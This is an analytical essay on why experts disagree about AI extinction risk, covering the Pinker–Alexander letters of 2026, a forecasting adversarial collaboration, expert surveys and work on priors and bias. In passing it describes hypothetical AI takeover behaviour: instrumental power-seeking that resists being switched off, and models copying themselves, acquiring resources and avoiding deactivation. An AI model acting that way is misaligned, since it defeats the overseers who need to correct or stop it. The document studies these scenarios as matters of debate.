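Pinker's version of the complaint is arithmetical. He says that a chain of hypothetical steps "exponentiates our ignorance with each link". If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has a 60% chance given the ones before, the whole chain has a chance of about 8%. So he is right that a story can sound plausible at every step and still be improbable. But 8% is close to the median in the AI Impacts survey, and a chain that weak would still justify a great deal of worry. To get down to the optimists' figures, the steps must be much less likely. At 20% each, the chain has a chance of about 0.03%. An optimist and a pessimist who are more than two hundredfold apart on extinction may therefore differ only by 20% against 60% on each of five questions. (The arithmetic also assumes that there is only one route to catastrophe. Each further route adds to the total.)

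Some of the pessimists' claims come with dates, so they can be checked. *AI 2027* was named for the year its writers thought most likely when they published it, though their medians were somewhat later. In November 2026 Zvi wrote that the worried should lose some credibility if 2027 passes quietly, but only about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in the 2016 election, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of upheaval in 2027 and a rival gives 1%. A quiet year would favour the rival by 0.99 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1, while an upheaval would favour the first forecaster by 30 to 1.

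### Denial, unread arguments and bad faith

Some pessimists have suggested calling the other side "deniers", by analogy with climate change. Other pessimists object that the evidence about AI is much more balanced. The charge is strongest against people who kept predicting that AI would stop improving, and Alexander has collected several such predictions by Pinker.

The charge of denial has less force against optimists who expected AI's progress. The policy writer Dean Ball says in *2023*, subtitled *Why I am Not a Doomer*, that he had followed deep learning for a decade and by 2023 thought that "actual, honest-to-goodness artificial intelligence" might be near. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, grants that AI is dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, and perhaps more so, but denies that sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. The cognitive scientist Marcus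 (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the extinction scenarios "absurd" but also says that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks. None of them denies that AI is powerful or dangerous, so the charge would have to be that they deny one particular danger. Whether that counts as denial depends on how strong the evidence for that danger is, which is itself in dispute.

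Pessimists also say that the optimists have not read them. Their usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything into them, including people. Pinker thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. But as Singal points out, pessimists use it to show that an AI could kill people without malice. They argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a machine that does not value power for its own sake may still seek it. The complaint against Pinker seems justified here. Another of his objections does address the scenario. He argues that a system clever enough to remake the world would be unlikely to misunderstand what people wanted from it.

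The optimists answer that the pessimists' case keeps changing. Barnett and colleagues say that no standard argument exists, and a critic who refutes one version may learn that the real case is a different one. This defense is weaker since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, which is the nearest thing the pessimists have to a standard text. Chilson addresses the book directly. But other pessimists reject its near-certainty of doom, so refuting the book is not enough to refute them.

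The charge of bad faith is the most damaging of the three, because a listener who accepts it has no reason to hear the other side. Zvi expects people to say that a quiet 2027 discredits every warning about AI, and calls this "usually in deeply bad faith". In October 2026, in *AI #189*, he wrote that opponents of AI safety were relying mainly on personal attacks, with effective altruism as the chief target. The attacks on Coxon after he resigned from Anthropic are good examples. Marcus found false claims about how long Coxon had worked there and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus defended Coxon's character and accepted him as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but he doubted Coxon's competence on other points and rejects his conclusion. An optimist who sorts a pessimist's claims this way is not acting in bad faith, and he learns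 more than he would by accepting or dismissing them all.

### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander is a good test of these charges because each had reason to respect the other. In 2021 Pinker wrote that a typical essay by Scott Alexander is "deeper, better reasoned, better referenced" and wittier than 99% of opinion pieces in the mainstream media. In a passage quoted on the page *Steven Pinker*, Alexander addressed readers who had lost respect for Pinker over his remarks on AI. He told them to treat Pinker as a "black box" that sometimes produces arguments, and to evaluate the arguments whether or not they respected him.

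On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, writing that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". He added that Pinker had mainly made or boosted claims that people fear AI only because they are male, that nobody can trust them because they live unconventionally, and that the public should laugh them out of the room.

Six days later Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the online magazine Quillette. He described such debates as "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", since they reduce a complex question to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He preferred bets on predictions that people can check. He apologised for any unintended offence, and called Alexander's brilliance enviable and his integrity inspiring. He said he had never criticised Alexander publicly or called him names, and that an attack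 on an idea is not an attack on a person. He still thought most of the extinction scenarios preposterous.

According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, Pinker also conceded in the letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to be so reckless. He named bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents as dangers he takes seriously, and recommended careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

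Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He was sorry that his challenge had brought a crowd of podcasters and debating societies down on Pinker, and he called Pinker's letter reasonable and charitable. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had not proposed one for that purpose. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. He did not withdraw his accusation, writing, "I think your public writing on this topic has been dishonorable." Pinker's defence had not fully answered that accusation either, because someone who has never insulted Alexander by name may still have repeated other people's insults against the group he belongs to.

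Alexander then took Pinker's arguments in order, starting with the claim that pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that his argument requires only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass human beings. He reminded Pinker that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, in 2022 and in 2023, when he noted that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander also argued that abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists find a general factor behind the abilities of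 rats and primates as well as people, and the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

The list of failed predictions is a strong reply because anyone can check it without trusting either man. It shows that Pinker was a poor judge of how fast AI would improve, which he had partly admitted. To show that a machine more intelligent than people would harm them, Alexander needs a separate argument about the machine's goals.

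Pinker published a much longer second answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), on 23 November. Its first heading is Alexander's "Really? *Really?*", followed by the passage from *AI 2027* in which the machines kill everyone. Pinker noted that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a comic verdict in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker's description of such numbers as "moods with decimal points". Robbins thinks the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. This makes them sound closer than they are, since Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI development and Pinker trusts engineering and oversight.

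In the letters, Pinker praised Alexander's integrity and assumed that they shared a commitment to the truth. Alexander did not return the compliment. For the agreement theorem to apply, Pinker would also have to think that the evidence supports Alexander's 20% or 33%, or something close to it, but he called the number a mood and so gave it no weight. Alexander impugned Pinker's honour and then went through his arguments one at a time, as his advice about black boxes recommends. Neither man had any reason to change his credence on hearing the other's.

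They also disagreed about what Pinker thought of Alexander. Pinker said he admired Alexander immensely, while Alexander believed that Pinker had been helping to portray people like him as paranoid. If Alexander is unsure how much of the praise to believe, he can't tell whether Pinker considered his opinion and rejected it or never considered it. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast episode with Pinker from four days after the second answer, lists Pinker's latest book, which is about common knowledge.

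### Pinker and Aaronson in 2022

Four years earlier Pinker had argued about much the same question without a quarrel. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* describes an email discussion in June 2022 about whether larger and larger language models would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Pinker, Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Aaronson and Pinker published their part of the discussion and then held a second round, reported in *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022).

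Pinker and Aaronson already thought well of each other. Pinker had consulted Aaronson while writing *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in which he was sceptical about AI catastrophe. Aaronson praised the book warmly in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* and joked that its worst factual error was the misspelling of his name in the preface.

Aaronson has worked on the agreement theorem, but he and Pinker did not reach agreement. In September 2026 Pinker still referred readers to the exchange for his view that intelligence is not a single quantity. They exchanged essays rather than probabilities, so this only loosely tests the theorem. They probably disagreed because they had different priors about what machines can do, or meant different things by "intelligence", rather than because they distrusted each other. Pinker's later admission about language models suggests that events influenced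 him more than the conversation had.

The tone in 2022 may have been pleasant partly because Aaronson was defending a claim about machines. By the time Alexander lost his temper, people were arguing about whether those who feared AI were worth listening to.

### Where a belief comes from

Many of the charges against pessimists are explanations of where their fear came from. One example is a New York Times essay, which Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* relays in Romanian. The essay treats alarm about AI as one in a series of American panics, following those over climate and Covid, and says the fear of AI comes ready-made from science fiction and the week's news. It also grants that some of these panics will prove better founded than others.

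The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. Someone who believes that smoking causes cancer only because all her friends are doctors is still right. A belief's origin counts against it only if the same process would have produced it whether or not it was true. In that case its holders are like captured speakers, and a listener should ignore them. But the fact that someone's fear of AI comes from science fiction is not evidence that AI is safe.

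Few of the explanations in this dispute show that people would hold their beliefs even if those beliefs were false. To discount the pessimists because many of them are men with unconventional lives, a critic would have to show that such men would fear AI however safe it was, and would still have to explain the views of Hinton, Bengio and half of the AI Impacts respondents. The optimists' beliefs can be explained in the same way. The Times essay traces part of the panic to people's expectation that their lives will stay stable and under control, but that expectation could also lead others to dismiss the warnings. Explaining only the other side's beliefs therefore doesn't show which side is right.

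How people came to a belief affects how much their agreement counts as evidence. If forty people fear AI because they read and trusted the same book, a listener learns little more from all forty than from one. If each of them checked the argument and might well have rejected it, each reader who accepted it adds some evidence, though less than a stranger who reached the conclusion by another route. Hinton, who came to the question from decades of work on neural networks, therefore adds more to Yudkowsky's testimony than Alexander does, and Hanania adds less to Pinker's than an optimist who had never spoken to Pinker would. How much less depends on how far their errors overlap, which usually nobody knows, including the people themselves.

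## How the two sides behave when they are brought together

Pinker and Alexander wrote for large audiences, and Coxon's critics posted on X. Public disputes like these probably make experts look more hostile than they are, because journalists have nothing to report when an expert quietly respects an opponent. A few research projects give a better view by putting people with opposing views in contact or asking many experts the same questions.

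From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel described earlier, held a tournament on threats to humanity. AI experts took part alongside superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. They often agreed about the near future. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. (AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, so both groups were too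 cautious.)

Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction. He thought even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Other readers suspected that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. The institute therefore ran a second project, in which a few people from each side spent much more time on this one question.

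### Eight weeks of argument

The second project was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 and brought together the two groups from the calculations above, which Rosenberg and colleagues call the concerned group (with a credence of 20%) and the sceptics (0.12%).

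Each group had 11 members. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and had stood out for explaining their forecasts and working with others well. Nine were superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers found this group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The study therefore mostly compares generalist forecasters with people close to AI safety, and leaves out the experts with middling estimates, who make up half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey.

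The sceptics read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

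The sceptics and the concerned participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

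Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave the political response as their reason. Only one cited a reason that sounds like it came from an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another changed an estimate only to correct a typing error.

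Some individuals on the two sides were closer than the medians suggest. The most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%. Many sceptics objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. One, who has the pseudonym Gus in the report, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The two groups agreed even more on longer-term questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would lead to at least one of a list of very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics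 expected this by 2450. Sceptics argued that AI might excel at mental work but lack control of the physical world, or that people might choose not to deploy it.

The two groups disagree about more than dates. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group put the probability at 32% and the sceptics at 1%. Their estimates for a milder catastrophe were closer, but still far apart.

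### What the participants thought of each other

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups described the sceptics' case in much the same way, writing that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger rests on theory without real examples. The sceptics also gave a recognisable account of the concerned group's case, including rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to hurry. Ignorance of the other side's arguments is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these 22 people disagreed.

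The sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the concerned group's own list began with this argument.

The missing argument reverses the sceptics' own. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi explained that sceptics list the steps to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while people in the concerned group list the steps to survival and multiply those. With five steps at 80% each, the probability of extinction is 33% if extinction requires all five, and 67% if survival does. Which calculation to use depends on what a person expects to happen by default, and the arithmetic can't settle that.

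Rosenberg and colleagues also describe this difference by noting that both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics found it extraordinary that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it extraordinary that humans would go on surviving alongside something more intelligent, since the arrival of humans had doomed the large mammals of most continents. These look like different priors, which two people could hold while thinking very well of each other.

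The participants thought well of each other to some extent. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the sceptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. But satisfaction is a vague measure, because a person can be satisfied with a courteous, punctual opponent and still think the opponent's reasoning is poor.

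The comments give a better idea of the doubts. Some participants said the other group had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong. A sceptic with the alias Blake wrote that the concerned group spends "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity", which is a mild form of the charge that AI pessimists are a cult. When Blake wrote out the concerned group's best arguments in its voice, they included a complaint about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". So at least one sceptic suspected that the concerned group found sceptics arrogant, whether or not it did.

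Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that neither group trusted the other's reasoning enough to update its opinions much. People can doubt someone's competence or truth-seeking in this way without ever questioning their honesty, and such doubt is much less bitter than the accusations Alexander and Pinker exchanged. The setting may have helped, since the organisers had picked people who worked well with others, paid them by the hour, and stepped in on the few occasions when discussion turned combative.

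### Whose change of mind counts

The participants also had to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their credences on the main question. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. For some of these, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how high they would put the risk if it happened. They spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

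For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. These people were the superforecasters from the tournament for the sceptics, and the safety researchers Christiano, Nanda, Soares, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah for the concerned group. The table gives each group's median credence in an existential catastrophe at the start of the project and its median answer for each event.

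| Event by 2030 | Concerned group, at the start | Concerned group, if it happens | Sceptics, at the start | Sceptics, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI, up from 0.4% | 25% | 28% | 0.1% | 1% |
| At least three of the five safety researchers say they have halved their estimates | 25% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the superforecasters raised their estimate from 0.4% to 5%, their odds would rise about 13-fold. The sceptics would then raise their own odds tenfold, a shift nearly as large as their peers'. If the safety researchers halved their estimate, the concerned group would lower its own even more, to a quarter of its previous value.

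Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this was simple deference. They think it more likely that participants took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that surprising evidence had emerged, which would probably convince them too. They could not separate this explanation from participants' wish to agree with their friends, and they leave that to later research.

The sceptics' response to the safety researchers comes closest in this study to the earlier test of mutual regard, which was whether one person's change of mind counts as evidence for another. Suppose a researcher moves from 20% to 10%. Under Bayes' rule, she must have seen evidence that favours safety by 2.25 to 1. A sceptic at 0.1% who trusted her reasoning and had not seen that evidence should drop to about 0.04%. But of the nine sceptics who answered this question, seven said they would not change their estimates.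 Gus explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and added that it would depend on why they had changed their minds.

Distrust of the researchers' reasoning can explain this indifference, but different priors alone can't. The evidence is limited, though. Each of the nine spent at most ten minutes on the question, and someone who already puts a risk at one in a thousand may not bother to lower it to one in 2,500. A sceptic might also assume that good news about AI would reach everyone, and so expect to learn nothing more from the researchers' change of mind. A question about the safety researchers becoming more worried would have been a harder test for the sceptics.

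The concerned group gave the sceptics somewhat more credit. Its median credence was 28% if the superforecasters became worried and 17% if they didn't. The concerned group thought there was a 30% chance that the superforecasters would become worried, while the sceptics put it at 5%. The change would therefore have surprised the concerned group less, which may be partly why it would have raised that group's estimate by only three points.

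The question about the safety researchers would, on average, push the two groups further apart than any other. Both groups thought the researchers would probably not halve their estimates. If they didn't, the concerned group would become more worried and the sceptics would not change their view, so the gap would widen even if everyone received the same honest report.

A question about AI models was expected to narrow the disagreement more than one about people. It asked whether the research group METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance, and would become slightly less worried if it didn't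 happen. But even this question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, because sceptics who see almost no chance of catastrophe cannot also expect to become alarmed.

Readers of the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about the lesson. One thought an argument is probably not good if it fails to move smart people with good forecasting records after so many hours. The same reader thought the concerned side had more reason to be biased, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right. But the sceptics' records come mostly from questions about politics and world affairs that were settled within two years, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, and it is unknown how well such forecasters do over eight decades.

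### What experts know about the other side's arguments

Unlike the 22 participants, most AI experts have not been made to study each other's views. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field measured how well experts know the ideas that AI safety researchers rely on. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers. Most of those ten had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

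The respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 63% for instrumental convergence, the argument, described above in connection with Pinker, that a machine may seek power whatever its goal is. Someone who has never come across that argument can hardly have a considered objection to it.

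Those who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field also found two clusters of beliefs, one treating AI as a tool that people control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. He suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

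The data give this explanation limited support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and opinions barely moved. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are stronger evidence against the explanation. They read the arguments, discussed them for a median of 80 hours and could summarise them accurately, but their median estimate rose by just 0.02 percentage points.

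Field's results suggest that a safety researcher is often right to suppose that a typical AI academic has not studied her arguments. The academic also has some basis for complaining about safety researchers' knowledge of machine learning. They knew slightly less about it than other respondents, though this finding is weak because there were only ten of them. Each side may suppose that the other would agree with it after doing the reading, but the adversarial collaboration gives both sides reason to doubt that.

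Some respondents wrote scornful comments about the texts. One objected to a text that extended recent trends into the future, writing, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." The remark was about competence, as most of Blake's were, and it may not be typical, because Field chose which comments to print. There was also common ground. Although 43% of the respondents thought that catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them.

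### What the arguments turn on

People who accuse their opponents of bad faith often assume that the other side has bad values and does not care whether humanity survives or whether the poor benefit from technology. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether values divide the two sides, using transcripts of 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast from 2018 to March 2026.

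They had several language models break down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models sorted the premises into forecasts, definitions, value judgements, claims about present facts and claims about causes, and filled in unstated premises that an argument needed. The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, more than 9,000 pairs. In each pair they looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were settled. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers.

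| Kind of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, far more than one would expect from how often speakers made such claims. Values were the source less often than one would expect, and definitions accounted for the rest. The pattern was different for AI companions, where speakers argued about what a genuine relationship is, though that part of the sample was too small to be sure.

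LeCun and Yampolskiy, the most confident optimist and pessimist quoted at the start, illustrate the result. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, so anyone who takes LeCun's lack of worry for indifference to human life has misunderstood him. LeCun expects AI to become powerful gradually, with many good systems available to counter a bad one. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and points out that there is no second chance after extinction. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether failures can be corrected, and whether past countermeasures to new technology are a useful guide.

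Koçak and colleagues analyze a speaker's arguments as stated, assuming that they are meant to be coherent but not that they are honest, and make no claims about motives. A guest who privately thinks that the other side is corrupt might never mention it, and if he did, it would be a premise about people, not AI. The podcast's long, friendly interviews also gave guests more reason to explain themselves than to attack anyone. So the analysis supports the view that the dispute is about causes and forecasts, but it can't show whether distrust keeps people from settling it.

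### A joint statement

In late 2025, Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027* published a statement of common ground with Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology. The two groups are among the most prominent people who expect fast and slow AI progress, respectively. They agreed, among other things, that alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI companies should be more transparent, and that if AI far more capable than people did arrive soon, it would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed about whether such AI will arrive soon.

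People do not usually sign a joint text with someone they think is lying or incapable of reasoning. The statement is good evidence that at least these signatories regarded each other as sincere and worth listening to, and it shows that such regard does not have to produce agreement. It is a small exception to the picture of two camps that only trade accusations. Under the agreement theorem's assumptions, the signatories should also have converged on dates. They may have started from different priors about how quickly societies adopt new inventions, much as the two groups in the adversarial collaboration seem to have started from different defaults. Or they may have thought each other honest and clever but suspected that the other side had fallen for a bad argument on this one question.

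Agreement was also easier because many of the shared claims were about what would follow if a certain kind of AI arrived, or about which policies make sense under either forecast. Two people can accept such claims without giving any weight to each other's estimates.

### How to measure regard directly

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, and Field asked about ideas, not the people who hold them. To measure regard directly, researchers would have to ask experts to rate the people who disagree with them.

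The wording would matter a great deal. If the survey asked about "AI doomers" or "sceptics" in general, respondents would probably think of Yudkowsky or LeCun. It would be better to show each expert the anonymous answers of another respondent from the other side, with his or her field, length of experience, credence in catastrophe and a few sentences of reasons. Four ratings would then separate the kinds of doubt that the earlier sections found to have different effects:

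- how likely it is that this person's stated credence is what he or she really believes
- how likely it is that the person would have given a different answer if the evidence had pointed the other way
- how well the person knows the relevant research and arguments
- how likely it is, all things considered, that the credence is the one that the person's evidence supports

The last rating is an estimate of p in Neeman's bound. If pessimists and optimists gave each other 95%, and each side knew the other did, distrust could not explain a gap of more than five percentage points. If they gave each other 60%, distrust could explain almost any gap found in the surveys.

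The survey would also have to ask each expert to guess how the other person would rate them. Common belief depends on these guesses as much as on the ratings, and researchers could check the guesses against the other side's actual answers. An accusation in the press shows what one expert thinks of another, but it gives little evidence of whether the accused knows what most of the accuser's colleagues think.

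Finally, the survey would need a question about behaviour, because people may claim more respect for their opponents than they act on. The question could say that the other person has doubled their estimate after seeing unpublished results, and ask what the respondent's own estimate would be now. A respondent who rates the other person as honest and competent but keeps the same estimate is either discounting that person for a reason the ratings missed or has not thought about what the ratings imply. The sceptics' answers about the five safety researchers suggest that this would be common.

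Only the usual tenth of the people asked would reply, and those who most distrust the other side may be the least willing to answer, particularly if they suspect that one side is paying for the survey. A sponsor that both sides accept would help. So would surveying members of a standing panel, since they have already agreed to answer future questions.

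## Whether either side is entitled to discount the other

An AI expert who ignores an opponent's estimate because the opponent is biased assumes that she is less biased. Experts on both sides make this assumption, so some of them must be wrong, and possibly all of them. Cowen and Hanson argue that most people who make it have no evidence for it and would object if someone else did the same.

### Favouring oneself

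They start by asking how people come to have different priors. Nobody can inherit an opinion on every subject she will later argue about, because human DNA has far too few bits to store them. But a person could inherit a general belief that she is better informed than other people and better at resisting bias. Her opinions on particular subjects can then come from chance. A researcher's first opinion about AI risk may depend on her mood when she heard of it, how someone framed the question and what else was on her mind. Another researcher, under different influences, forms a different opinion. If each assumes that she has handled these influences better than the other, neither will change her mind when they meet.

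A side that assumes, without evidence, that the other is less honest in seeking the truth has a prior that favours itself. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another survey, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field.

People dislike self-favouring assumptions in others. They complain about a school administrator who favours his own son for an award, or a manager who trusts his own judgement on an engineering question over that of better-qualified staff. The critics usually think the manager honestly believes something flattering without good reason, not that he is lying. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people uphold a rule against self-favouring priors and break it themselves. They therefore call typical disagreements dishonest. An AI expert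 could be sincere and still disagree dishonestly in this sense.

People seldom notice when they break the rule against self-favouring priors. Someone who contradicts herself can hardly deny it once another person points it out, but someone with a self-favouring prior can always blame the disagreement on the other person's faults. Such a prior can also be useful, since scientists with too much faith in their projects may work harder. Many academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or risk paralysing self-doubt.

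The argument is about typical people, so LeCun or Yudkowsky may still have evidence that he reasons about AI better than his critics do. But he needs such evidence, and his feeling of having reasoned well is not enough, because his critics have that feeling too.

### Which of the two one happens to be

Cowen and Hanson put the rule more exactly as a condition they call indexical independence. (Indexicals are words such as "I", which refer to different people depending on who uses them.) Whether John or Mary is more reliable can depend on their experience, intelligence and education, but not on which of them one is. John violates the condition if his prior implies that he would think John the better reasoner if he were John, and Mary the better reasoner if he were Mary.

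Hinton and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, could each be given two files that describe them without naming them. One file describes a scientist who gives at least a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity, and the other describes one who gives less than 0.01%. Either man might find a reason in the files to trust one scientist more, such as the fact that one of them runs a company, and he could use that reason whichever file was his. But if he would think the two about equally reliable until he learned which file was his, and then trust that one far more, he would be breaking the condition.

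Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, examines what a person can consistently believe about how she came by her prior. He imagines her at a point before she knows which priors nature has given to whom, and calls her credences at that point her pre-prior. Her prior should be what she gets by updating the pre-prior on who received which. If q is her pre-prior, E is some claim, and P and P′ are two different priors, then

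q(E | she has P and he has P′) = P(E), and

q(E | she has P′ and he has P) = P′(E).

If she thinks E is equally likely in the two situations, the left-hand sides are equal. P(E) and P′(E) must then be equal too, so the two people agree about E.

Suppose two AI experts have the same information, but one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.1%. They agree that the difference comes from temperament, since she is a worrier and he is not. If she thinks she could as easily have inherited the relaxed temperament, she can keep her 20% only by believing that AI would have been 200 times less likely to cause a catastrophe in that case. But her genes have no effect on how dangerous AI is. Hanson's example is two astronomers who disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can attribute the difference to ordinary inheritance, because the laws of inheritance apply equally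 to both and have nothing to do with the size of the universe.

An expert who explains a disagreement by differing priors therefore needs a reason to think that whatever produced her prior was better at tracking the truth. Forty years of work on neural networks is a difference in information, which the other expert can take into account, so it is not such a reason.

*Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality* quotes an objector who supposes that he would have held much worse beliefs if he had lived in the Dark Ages. He thinks he would simply have been mistaken then, and that this gives him no reason to doubt himself now. Hanson replied that his argument concerns sane people who commonly believe each other to be sane. That limits its use here, because LeCun calls Amodei deluded and so does not grant that he is sane. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* says the argument is not clearly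 right but would be a strong reason to accept common priors if it were.

Accusing the other side of delusion or bias does offer an explanation of whose origins were luckier. But whether someone is biased is a question of fact, like whether John or Mary has better eyesight. Cowen and Hanson say that if two people pool their evidence about it and still disagree, the new disagreement is no less of a problem than the old one. So an expert who attributes the dispute over extinction to the other side's bias still has to explain why the two sides disagree about who is biased.

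### Seeing bias in opponents

People readily judge others to be more biased than themselves. In three surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross had people read short descriptions of common biases and rate how subject to them they were, compared with the average American in one survey, classmates in a seminar in another, and fellow travellers at an airport in the third. In all three, people rated themselves as less biased than the others. Some may have been right about the average American, but the members of a seminar cannot, on the whole, be less biased than their own classmates.

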